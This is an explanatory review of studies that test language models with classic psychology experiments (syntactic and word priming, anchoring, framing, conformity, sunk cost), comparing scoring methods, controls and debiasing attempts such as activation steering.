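Priming affects the text that models write, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. A prepositional prime raises prepositional completions from 9.1% to 27.3%, but a double-object prime also raises them, to 19.9%. More than half of the increase therefore comes from reading any sentence in which somebody gives something to somebody, and about 7 percentage points come from the matching structure. For double-object completions, the matching structure adds about 5 points, which more than doubles a low rate. The prepositional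 structure therefore appears to prime more strongly if the effect is measured in percentage points, but the double-object structure does if it is measured as a relative increase.

The coherent condition is harder to interpret because its openings repeat a noun from the prime, so the increase could come from either the connected story or the repeated word. Completions that matched the prime's structure also reused more of its vocabulary. Pucci and colleagues do not treat this as proof that one kind of repetition causes the other. Some of the overlap may simply result from the shared structure, since prepositional sentences are likely to contain "to".

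Scoring generated text also requires deciding which structure each completion has. A standard software tool extracted the first sentence correctly for only 67% of a hand-checked sample, and Pucci and colleagues wrote rules that raised this to 98%. The classifier they then trained to label the structures was perfect on test sentences built like its training data, and 86% to 90% accurate on text from three of the models. However, most completions have neither structure, so a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on the completions that have one. On text from one model, EuroLLM-1.7B, only half of the completions the classifier labelled prepositional were prepositional, and it missed nearly half of those that were.

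If these mistakes were equally common in every condition, they would mostly blur the differences. But the classifier learned from sentences much like the primes, and primed completions borrow words from the primes, so it may wrongly label more of those completions as having the target structure. Pucci and colleagues checked this by labelling a sample by hand for three models. With unrelated primes, prepositional completions rose from 6%, 11% and 6% without a prime to 15%, 19% and 22%, but only the last increase was statistically reliable. Double-object completions hardly changed. None of the differences was reliable when the comparison was a prime with neither structure. Each hand-labelled rate rests on about a hundred completions, too few to detect a rise of a few points, so these rates don't contradict the larger result. They support it only partly, and the size of the effect in generated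 text remains uncertain.

Probability scores avoid the labelling problem and can detect shifts too small to appear in a few hundred samples. They are better for testing whether a model responds to a feature at all, while generated text is better for testing whether a reader would notice the effect. Generated text is also the only option for models whose developers do not release probabilities. Since the two methods have different errors, a result that appears with both is much more convincing than a large score on one.

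### Repeated words in base and post-trained models

Pucci and colleagues used only base models so that instruction training would not influence the results. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, examined that influence using a simpler kind of priming, word repetition. They tested seven base models and eight post-trained ones, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and gave similar tasks to people.

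In the sorting task, a model classified 182 nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. The score was the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and priming was the change in this score since the noun's first appearance. In the completion task, the model filled the gap in four different sentences for each target word, all of which only weakly suggested that word.

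All seven base models gained from repetition in both tasks, and the gain did not depend on how many other words separated the repetitions. By the fourth appearance in the sorting task, their margins had risen by 5.04 to 6.89. Of the eight post-trained models, six gained less, between 2.05 and 3.80, and in the other two the margin fell. The gain in post-trained models also tended to shrink as more words separated the repetitions. After correction for multiple tests, this decline was significant in five of the eight in the sorting task and in six in the completion task.

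Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came in four sizes, which allows a comparison within one family. The figures are average changes by the fourth appearance.

| Model size (parameters) | Sorting, base | Sorting, post-trained | Completion, base | Completion, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +5.18 | +3.78 | +2.11 | +1.78 |
| 3 billion | +5.59 | +3.31 | +2.42 | +1.32 |
| 7 billion | +5.52 | +2.31 | +2.78 | +1.14 |
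| 14 billion | +5.32 | −4.14 | +2.95 | +0.61 |

The gap between base and post-trained versions widens with size in both tasks. The reversal at 14 billion parameters occurs only in sorting, as does the other reversal, in the post-trained Mistral 7B. So the weaker gain after post-training is fairly general across these models, while the reversal may be specific to sorting.

People resembled neither group of models exactly. In the sorting task, repetition cut 40 participants' response times from 648 to 539 milliseconds. In the completion task, 38 participants produced the target word 11.2% of the time without having seen it, 28.4% after seeing it once and 41.7% after seeing it three times. Like the post-trained models, people gained less from repetition at greater distances, but it never harmed them. Only the general patterns are comparable, because the human sorting test used just 10 of the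 182 nouns, and response times and log probabilities are measured in different units.

Ren and Wang describe the base models' processing as automatic and the post-trained models' as controlled, psychologists' terms for fast, reflex-like processing and slower processing that depends on context. When a noun returned in the sorting task, the model's earlier answer to it was still in the prompt. In follow-up tests, replacing those answers with dots cut the base models' gain to about 15% of its former size, so most of the gain came from having the answer there to copy rather than from seeing the noun again. The same change produced an average effect of −2.36 in the post-trained models. This figure is difficult to interpret because a list of questions answered with dots is an odd prompt for a model trained for conversation.

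The strongest evidence about the mechanism comes from disabling attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ren and Wang identified the ten heads whose attention to a noun's earlier appearances best predicted priming. Disabling them cut the gain in the base version of Llama 3 from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling ten random heads cut it only to 6.12. In the post-trained version, disabling the selected heads barely changed the gain (2.05 to 1.97). The base model's priming therefore relies on attention to earlier appearances, while the post-trained model's smaller gain depends on something else.

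It is still unknown which part of post-training causes the change. Developers combine several kinds of training at this stage, and Ren and Wang note that a general tendency to avoid repetition could explain the pattern just as well as controlled processing could. The post-trained models also received their prompts in chat format, so they differed from the base models in more than training. In Llama 3, the contrast held across three wordings of the task, so it is unlikely to be due to phrasing alone. Priming results from a base model may therefore not hold for the post-trained version that people use.

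### Why a shift in probability may leave the answer unchanged

Whether a shift changes a model's answer depends on the starting margin. If the margin in favour of "living" is 8, the odds are nearly 3,000 to 1. A fall of 4.14, the average for the largest post-trained Qwen model, leaves odds of about 47 to 1, so the model will still almost always answer "living". From a starting margin of 3, the same fall would make the wrong answer about three times as likely as the right one. The priming score is the same in both cases, so a researcher interested in decisions also has to report the starting margins or count the changed answers.

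The structural experiments give good evidence that models carry some information about structure from one sentence to the next, mixed with information about particular words and their meaning. They are less relevant to decisions, because "sent the teacher a letter" and "sent a letter to the teacher" mean the same thing. Studies of how earlier text affects a model's decisions have to measure those decisions directly.

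## Running the classic judgement and decision experiments on a model

Most researchers borrow vignettes from the psychology of judgement to test whether irrelevant text or wording changes a model's decisions. They choose a bias and the standard of reasoning it violates, write a control and a treatment version of a vignette, collect the model's answers to both, and score the difference. Studies that made different choices at these steps have reached opposite conclusions about the same bias.

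### From a bias to a score

In some experiments, an answer counts as an error because it breaks a rule of logic. In the "Linda problem", people read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active. Many then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In tests of other biases, no single answer is wrong, and the error is letting an irrelevant detail change the answer.

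*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes an anchoring test that illustrates how to write the control and treatment versions. In the control, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must choose what share of a budget to allocate to social media promotion, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment adds one question just before the choice, asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

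The researcher then collects answers, usually several per prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked three OpenAI models to predict things like share prices and temperatures, 30 times per prompt. In 78 of 108 cases without an anchor, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same number all 30 times, so repeating the prompt added almost no information.

For numerical answers, the usual score is the anchoring index, which comes from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman. As Jones and Steinhardt describe it, one group of students estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, and new groups did the same after seeing an upper or lower bound. The index compares the answers after the two anchors:

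Anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 100 and 500, and the median answers are 220 and 340. The index is (340 − 220) / (500 − 100) = 0.30, so the answers moved by 30% of the distance between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. A control condition without an anchor is still useful, because the index can't show which anchor was responsible. If the control median is also 220, the low anchor had no effect and the high anchor caused the whole shift.

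In one of Lou and Sun's questions, raising the hint by 600 raised the average answer by 123 for GPT-4, 317 for GPT-4o and 399 for GPT-3.5. These changes give indices of 0.21, 0.53 and 0.66, using averages instead of medians. Across all the questions and models, the answers moved in the same direction as the hints in 151 of 162 comparisons. But many hints were reasonable evidence about the answer, such as a share's lowest and highest price the week before.

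*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared irrelevant anchors with informative ones by attributing the same number to an unrelated random-number generator in some prompts and to a reliable reference source in others. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. Because the quantities differed greatly in size, Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the anchors and estimates, so it measures proportional change. With the random numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, while Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.95. However, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too many questions correctly in a preliminary check, so Jhang dropped them from the main anchoring tests. A low index on questions a model can already answer,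 such as the height of a mountain, may reflect knowledge more than resistance to bias.

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to different numbers after an anchor of 10 and after an anchor of 65, rather than sampling its answers.

The framing effect is simpler to score because it is the difference between two choice rates. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% and 22% of people chose the certain option under the two framings, an effect of 50 percentage points. With greedy decoding, the score for a single vignette can only be −100, 0 or 100. The researcher needs sampled answers or many vignettes to measure anything in between.

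### Vignettes and content effects

The best-known early study is Binz and Schulz (2022), *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They gave the largest version of GPT-3 twelve famous problems. If a problem offered only the correct answer and the usual human mistake, they added a third option so that the model could make a different mistake. GPT-3 solved six problems and made the usual human mistake on the other six, including the Linda problem.

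Binz and Schulz warned against concluding that GPT-3 reasoned like a person. The model had probably seen the problems, or similar ones, in its training text, and small edits to them caused serious errors. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In a version of the Wason card task, it correctly chose A and 7 when the cards appeared in the order A, K, 4, 7, but it chose A and K when the order was 4, 7, A, K.

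They therefore also gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles, where a memorised answer was less likely to help. It did better than chance but worse than people. On pairs of gambles from Kahneman and Tversky's work, its choice probabilities showed three of the six human biases they looked for: a framing effect, a preference for certain outcomes, and a tendency to give more weight to the difference between 1% and 2% than to that between 41% and 42%. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

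Lampinen and colleagues wrote new items for their study of believable and unbelievable conclusions, so memorised answers were less of a concern. Most of the effect of believability came from the believable conclusions, which models and people both tended to accept whether or not the argument was valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the argument's validity had more effect on the answers of people and most of the models. When nonsense words replaced real ones, models and people both leaned slightly towards answering "valid".

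The effect of content also depended on the difficulty of the task. When the task was only to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", both people and models were highly accurate, and believability had no significant effect on accuracy. In the much harder Wason task, a realistic rule significantly helped people and three of the five models. Among arguments of the same type, the models also had more difficulty with those that people tended to get wrong. This is better evidence of similarity than a matching overall error rate, which two very different processes could easily produce.

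### Three large batteries

Later studies tested many biases at once. Malberg and colleagues covered 30 biases that often appear in writing about management. They wrote a template for each and had GPT-4o fill the gaps with details from 200 workplace scenarios, five times per scenario, which produced 30,000 tests. They checked 300 of these by hand and found three flawed ones. They gave the tests to 20 models and scored each pair of answers from −1 to 1, with positive scores for shifts in the direction expected of people.

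Most average scores were positive, including 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. Two were strongly negative, those for status quo bias (the preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it). In both cases the models preferred change. Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's bias and its size or general ability.

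That last comparison used absolute scores, which ignore the direction of each shift. A program that picked options at random had an average score of zero because its positive and negative shifts cancelled out, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any model (the models averaged 0.36). Absolute scores therefore mix bias with inconsistency, and a model with a lower score may just be more consistent, not less biased.

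Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases. They collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models and counted how often a model chose the answer that reflected the bias. The rate ranged from 17.8% in OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it fell to 38.9% at 7 billion parameters and 30.6% at both 32 billion and 72 billion.

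Knipper and colleagues also wrote each prompt at five levels of detail. More detail usually reduced biased answers. For availability, judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, biased answers fell from 27.8% with the shortest prompts to 12.9% at the fourth level. But for overattribution, explaining behaviour by someone's character instead of their situation, they rose from 33.3% to 47.7% at the third level. Knipper and colleagues suggest the extra detail drew attention to the misleading part of the scenario.

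The third battery comes from economics. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 16 classic questions to 12 models, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences (what the model would choose) and ten were about beliefs (what is true or likely). They classified each answer as rational, as human-like if it matched the usual human error, or as "other".

One preference question has two parts. In the first, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a guaranteed $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a guaranteed loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the safe option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first part and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs,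 while Llama 3 70B chose the safe option in both parts every time.

Newer and larger models generally gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational ones about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes preferences more human-like and that more data and computing power make beliefs more rational, but they did not test either explanation.

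In a separate forecasting task, six models saw charts of random series and predicted the next values. The smaller models overestimated how much each value depended on the one before it, as people do. The larger models were close to correct when predicting one step ahead but made the same error five steps ahead. So larger models do have an advantage on beliefs, but it is limited.

The result for preferences is less secure. It rests on six questions, and models often answered a question the same way all 100 times, so a single question can change the result considerably. The increase in human-like preferences was statistically significant for newer models but not for larger ones. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier.

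### Trying to correct the biases

Bini and colleagues tested whether instructions could make the answers more rational. They began some prompts by asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second gain was only marginally significant. Asking the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

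More elaborate instructions did no better. On three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which did not help. They also tried summarizing Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human errors and telling the model to avoid those errors. Rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but the summary may instead have acted as a prime, since it described the human pattern of choices in detail just before the model chose.

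Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias. The study gave 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items to seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared models or settings that reason before answering with similar ones that do not. The average size of the bias was 0.031 higher with reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could be due to chance. Bias also did not reliably fall as the models used more reasoning tokens, though none of them averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on an item. Anchoring was lower on all five anchoring items when the models were told to restate every number in the prompt before answering, but the reduction was only 0.015, from a starting score of 0.163, and five items are too few to establish it.

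Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to reduce bias both with instructions and by directly changing a model's internal computation. They grouped biases into four families: judgement (including anchoring), information processing, social stereotypes, and response habits such as choosing the first option in a list. Instructions against bias were very effective for response habits, improving a measure of how consistent answers stayed when the options were reordered by 40.5 points. For judgement, however, the instructions reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, where accuracy meant matching the model's own answer to the control version.

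The internal method, activation steering, changes a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Huang and colleagues recorded activations for pairs of prompts, one encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other describing the shortcut as unreliable. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference between the averages as the "direction" of the bias. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of this direction from its activations.

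Steering cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. On 25 ordinary benchmarks, it lowered Llama's score by less than one percentage point on average. Qwen's score fell by 19.0 points when it was steered against judgement biases and by 10.8 points for information-processing biases, but only by about 1 point or less for the other two families of bias. For most uses, a 19-point loss would outweigh the reduction in bias.

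It is also doubtful that steering removed the biases themselves. When Huang and colleagues subtracted random directions instead, the learned directions did better by only 1.6%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's activations in general. The learned direction also may not represent the bias, because the paired prompts contained different instructions and the direction could capture the model's response to those.

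### Why the batteries disagree

| Study | Scope | How it scores bias | Effect of size or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | 30 biases, 20 models | Shift between control and treatment, divided by the larger answer | No clear effect of size |
| Knipper and colleagues | 8 biases, 45 models | Share of answers that match the biased option | Less bias with size, up to about 32 billion parameters |
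| Bini and colleagues | 16 questions, 12 models | Rational, human-like or other | Larger models less rational on preferences, more rational on beliefs |
| Kraishan | 6 biases, 7 models | Shift between control and treatment, divided by the length of the scale | No reliable effect of reasoning |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 families of bias, 3 models | A different measure for each family | Not tested |

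Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Knipper and colleagues included many very small models, and most of the improvement they found with size was among these. A study that started at 30 billion parameters would have found little improvement. Very small models can also hide an improvement with size. In Malberg and colleagues' tests, the smallest Llama model had one of the lowest levels of bias, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of cases.

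The answer format can affect results as much as the choice of model. Jhang asked the same models for a single number and also for five estimates with a weight for each, then took the weighted average of the five. For random anchors, switching from the single number to the weighted average lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.946 to 0.338 and raised that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 0.039 to 0.197. Qwen3-8B was therefore about 24 times as susceptible as gpt-oss-120b when giving single answers, but less than twice as susceptible when giving five estimates. The large batteries also differ in format. Knipper and colleagues let models answer freely and used software to identify the chosen option, whereas Bini and colleagues required a choice, a confidence level, a short explanation and a label for the type of reasoning.

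Studies also disagree about what counts as biased. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, the choice is between 100 certain coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and they count the certain option as biased. But under expected utility theory, a cautious person can rationally accept a lower average in return for certainty. Bini and colleagues ask a two-part question and count playing safe both times as rational but gambling both times as "other", although it is equally consistent. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) gives 1 point for a biased answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for the correct one, so a model that always gives the ambiguous answer gets the same average as one that gives the biased answer half the time and the correct answer the other half.

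Even a small difference in the formula can change the score. Malberg and colleagues usually divide the shift by the larger of the two answers, so on a percentage scale, a move from 10% to 20% scores 0.5 but a move from 80% to 90% scores 0.11. Kraishan divides by the length of the scale, so both moves score 0.1.

This can't explain the most striking conflict, which is over framing. Malberg and colleagues reported an average effect of +0.41, while Kraishan, using items from the same collection, reported −0.336 and concluded that newer models reverse the human effect. Kraishan suggests that the newer models, the repeated sampling or the small selection of items might be responsible, but the cause may simply be a difference between the formulas. Both multiply the shift by +1 or −1, depending on the direction expected of people. However, Malberg and colleagues calculate the shift as control minus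 treatment, while Kraishan's published formula uses treatment minus control. Unless Kraishan's software allowed for this, it would report a human-like framing effect as a reversed one. The claim of a reversal is therefore weak until someone checks the sign. Kraishan's comparison of models with and without reasoning is not affected, because it uses only the size of each shift.

Finally, averaging unlike biases into one score can hide important differences between models. In Knipper and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini chose the biased answer at almost the same overall rate, 17.9% and 17.8%. But on framing, GPT-4.1 did so 19.0% of the time and o4-mini only 5.9%, while on overattribution the rates were 10.6% for GPT-4.1 and 34.4% for o4-mini. An employer who wants help assessing job candidates would have good reason to prefer GPT-4.1 for its lower overattribution rate, despite the similar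 overall scores.

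## Ruling out other explanations of an apparent bias

A model may answer the control and treatment versions of a vignette differently without being biased. It may have recognised a famous experiment and reproduced the published result. The cue may have been reasonable evidence. Or the answer may be so unstable that almost any change of wording would have changed it. Each explanation predicts different results, so researchers can test it by adding a suitable control.

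### Recognising the experiment

Models learn from text that describes the classic experiments and their results, so many researchers write new items. *Anchors in the Machine*, for instance, uses alternative questions and anchors, along with a positive control to check that the method can detect an effect. New items stop a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it may still recognise the kind of experiment and give the answers participants usually give.

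*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) separated these possibilities with a benchmark, PsyAgentBench, that presents each experiment in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment ("a replication of the Asch conformity experiment") or presents the task as a routine exercise, and the content is either the textbook material or an invented equivalent. For example, the disease problem becomes a story about failures in a fictional logistics operation, and general-knowledge questions become questions about made-up commodities. Bose also ran every version with no personality description, with an agreeable one and with a disagreeable one. The released data contain 41,904 trials, including trials from two experiments that Bose left out of the main results because they did not work on a model.

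If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, it depends on telling the model what the test is. If the effect shrinks when invented content replaces the textbook material, memory of the original is a likely cause of the effect. A general tendency should appear in all four versions. The table shows the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B without a personality description, next to the human figures that Bose took from earlier studies.

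| Experiment and measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of wrong answers that follow the group) | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring (median index) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Framing (difference in choice of the certain option) | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
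| Sunk cost (difference in decisions to continue) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |

In Asch's experiment, people judge which of three lines matches a reference line after several accomplices have all given the same wrong answer. Bose replaced the accomplices with five scripted agents whose wrong answers appeared in a shared transcript. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B ignored the agents in all 120 trials of each version. When the prompt named it, the model usually followed them on the textbook task. In some responses it stated the correct answer before giving the agents' answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models followed the agents in less than 1% of trials in all four versions. A researcher who mentioned Asch in the prompt would have concluded that gpt-oss-120B conforms more than twice as often as people do.

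Telling the model the experiment's name also hints at the behaviour the experiment usually produces, because "conformity experiment" comes close to an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving the model the wrong name, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, but has not yet tried it. If the model then stopped conforming, the particular name would matter; otherwise, being told that it was in an experiment would be enough to make it conform.

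The framing result can't be simple recall of the published numbers, because the effect was larger on the invented scenario than on the textbook one. The model may instead have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments reverse their choices. Without the name, it showed almost no effect even on the famous disease problem, which it had very probably seen in training. So if it recognised the problem, recognition alone did not produce the effect.

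The near-zero framing scores are weaker evidence than they look. Without the name, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both framings, which left little room for a difference to appear. A more attractive gamble would have made a better test. The sunk-cost result has a similar weakness. Sunk-cost bias means continuing with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. The vignettes stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so even a model with some sunk-cost bias might choose correctly.

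One of the Llama results shows memory of particular content more clearly. When the prompt both named Asch's experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook lines but only 3.8% on invented symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, switching from lines to symbols lowered the rate only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The comparison between the models is rough, because the Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when no group was present.

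In a fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between two arbitrary groups, a task psychologists use to study favouritism. Without a personality description, gpt-oss-120B refused between 10.0% and 23.8% of the time, depending on the version. Because refusals removed a different share of answers from each version, the favouritism scores of the remaining answers are hard to compare. Bose's software at first counted the refusals as unreadable output, because its list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes and the refusals contained curly ones.

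Bose tested conformity on three models but ran the other four experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. The contrast between biases that depend on the name and biases that do not is therefore a finding about one model. Other studies need both comparisons too, because either could change their conclusions.

### When an anchor is reasonable evidence

Naming the experiment hardly affected anchoring. Across all the personality descriptions, the anchoring index was 0 on known facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. The high index on invented quantities may reflect sensible use of the anchor rather than extreme bias because, as Bose points out, the anchor was the only information the model had about them.

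A standard rule for combining two independent estimates shows how sensible behaviour can produce a high index. Suppose the model's own estimate has a typical error of s, and the anchor comes from a source with a typical error of r. The best combination is

Combined estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own estimate, where w = s² / (s² + r²)

If the anchor rises by 100, the combined estimate rises by 100w, so the anchoring index equals w. Suppose the source is typically wrong by 100. An estimator whose own error is 10 should have an index of 0.01, one whose error is 100 should have 0.50, and one whose error is 1,000 should have 0.99. All three indices are rational, and the middle one would match the human figure in the table. But if the anchor is random, it carries no information, so w should be 0 however little the estimator knows.

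The index alone therefore can't establish a bias. The researcher also has to vary the stated source of the number, as Jhang did with the random-number generator and the reliable reference source, and subtract the index for the random source from the index for the reliable one. If a model scored 0.6 with the reliable source and 0.1 with the random one, the difference of 0.5 would suggest it was mostly using the number as evidence. A score of 0.6 with both would mean it was ignoring the source.

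Qwen3-8B's average index of about 0.95 with random numbers is hard to defend as a use of evidence. Planned tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b found no significant anchoring to random numbers. However, a small difference between the effects of random and "reliable" numbers is not always a fault. Jhang's "reliable" numbers were wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that knew the right answer had good reason to ignore both kinds. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that Jhang cites, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and presents them through several parts of the prompt.

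An ordinary anchoring question can suggest that its number is relevant. Asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords implies that 2,500 is plausible. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models with 60 questions of this kind and 40 others that followed an irrelevant statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114". In eight models, the irrelevant numbers produced anchoring on a smaller share of questions than the comparison questions did. The share was 12.8% against 36.7% for GPT-4o, and 5.0% against 33.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched on. This fits the idea that models partly treat the comparison question as a hint. However, the two sets contained different questions and used different thresholds for anchoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

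A model's confidence also affects its susceptibility to anchors. In a 2026 study, Owusu and Feldman found that models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate (summarised in Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*). The combination rule predicts this if s is the model's estimate of its own error, which may differ from its actual error. Whether shifting towards the anchor is a mistake still depends on the anchor's source. Shifting a correct but hesitant answer towards a slot machine's number is a mistake under any reasonable standard.

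Lou and Sun found that telling models to ignore the anchor was not enough to prevent anchoring, nor was asking them to reason step by step or reflect on their answers. They recommend collecting hints from several angles so that no single one dominates. Many of the hints in their experiments were real evidence, so a model told to ignore them had to discard useful information to comply. A model that keeps using a number after being told to ignore it has failed to follow the instruction, but its estimate may be no worse.

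Telling a model to ignore information can also introduce a new shift in its answers. In a separate experiment on hindsight, Jhang asked models how likely an outcome was, then told them that it had happened and asked them to reconstruct their earlier prediction. Some prompts also told them to set the outcome aside. Leaving out this instruction raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.93 percentage points. But with the instruction, the average estimates were below the original predictions in all four model configurations that were formally tested. The models may have overcorrected, but the experiment can't establish this. A fresh prompt without the anchor is a safer control than an instruction to disregard it.

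### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses from the same person can improve accuracy, so a similar method might reduce an anchor's effect on a model. Jhang's method takes a weighted average of five estimates. In one example, estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% had weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which gave 1.925%. The same model had answered 2% when asked for a single number.

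Asking for five estimates greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring to random numbers but increased gpt-oss-120b's. Both results are descriptive averages and were not among Jhang's 45 confirmatory tests, which covered five model configurations. Only one of those tests found an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as important, and in that test the method made the model's answers worse. gpt-oss-120b had been told that an outcome had happened, so it should have put the outcome's probability close to 100%, but asking for five estimates increased its average error by about 10 percentage points.

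A follow-up with four models helps explain why the method is unreliable. On probability problems with exact answers, the average error was 5.05 percentage points when models were asked for a single estimate, 7.75 when asked for several, and 10.51 when asked for several with weights. Asking for several estimates and asking for weights therefore each added about 2.7 points. The way the estimates were combined hardly mattered, since the error changed by only about 0.05 points when Jhang ignored the weights and averaged the same estimates equally.

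Asking for a short worked calculation instead reduced the average error to 0.76 points. On another set of problems, it removed a 9.22-point gap between positively and negatively worded versions of the same calculation. That gap apparently came from a failure to do the arithmetic rather than from a framing effect. The five-estimate format can't isolate anchoring either, because changing the prompt can make answers better or worse for unrelated reasons.

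### When any change of wording moves the answer

A prompt with an anchor usually adds a whole sentence, not just a number. If the control prompt has neither, the sentence itself could cause the shift in the model's answers. Owusu and colleagues kept the sentence in both prompts and replaced the number in the control with a string of X's of the same token length. They gave 100 estimation questions, each with nine answer options, to base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options.

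Low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it in all four models. In the post-trained Qwen model, low anchors lowered it by 14.1% of the range of options and high anchors raised it by 20.2%. In the post-trained Llama model, the shifts were only 6.3% and 2.3%. The matched control rules out the extra sentence as the cause. The opposite directions of the shifts are further evidence, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to lower estimates after low numbers and raise them after high ones.

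The effect still depended on the answer format. The post-trained Qwen model shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. With two options, high anchors lowered its estimates on average, so a study using that format would have reported a reversed effect for the same model and source of questions.

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the internal connections that carry the effect. Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of the most important connections. The connections identified for one kind of anchor accounted for the effect of the other almost as well, and far better than randomly chosen ones. This suggests that each model uses largely the same mechanism to respond to irrelevant numbers, whether low or high. The connections found in a base model worked less reliably in its post-trained version,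 and vice versa, so a correction developed on one may fail on the other.

In their slot-machine test, Huang, Bie and colleagues compared answers with and without the irrelevant statement, but had no matched sentence. They counted a difference as anchoring when it was statistically significant and the average relative change exceeded 20% in either direction, so a shift away from the number could count as anchoring towards it. Their figures show that an irrelevant statement often changes an answer, but not that the number was always the cause.

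The same problem arises when a model grades other models' work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared three grading prompts: an ordinary one, one that added notes containing an earlier score, and one that added only the wording that presented the task as a revision. The full notes lowered the grades given by seven of eight models. They generally had a larger effect than the revision wording alone, but they also added other information besides the score, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score.

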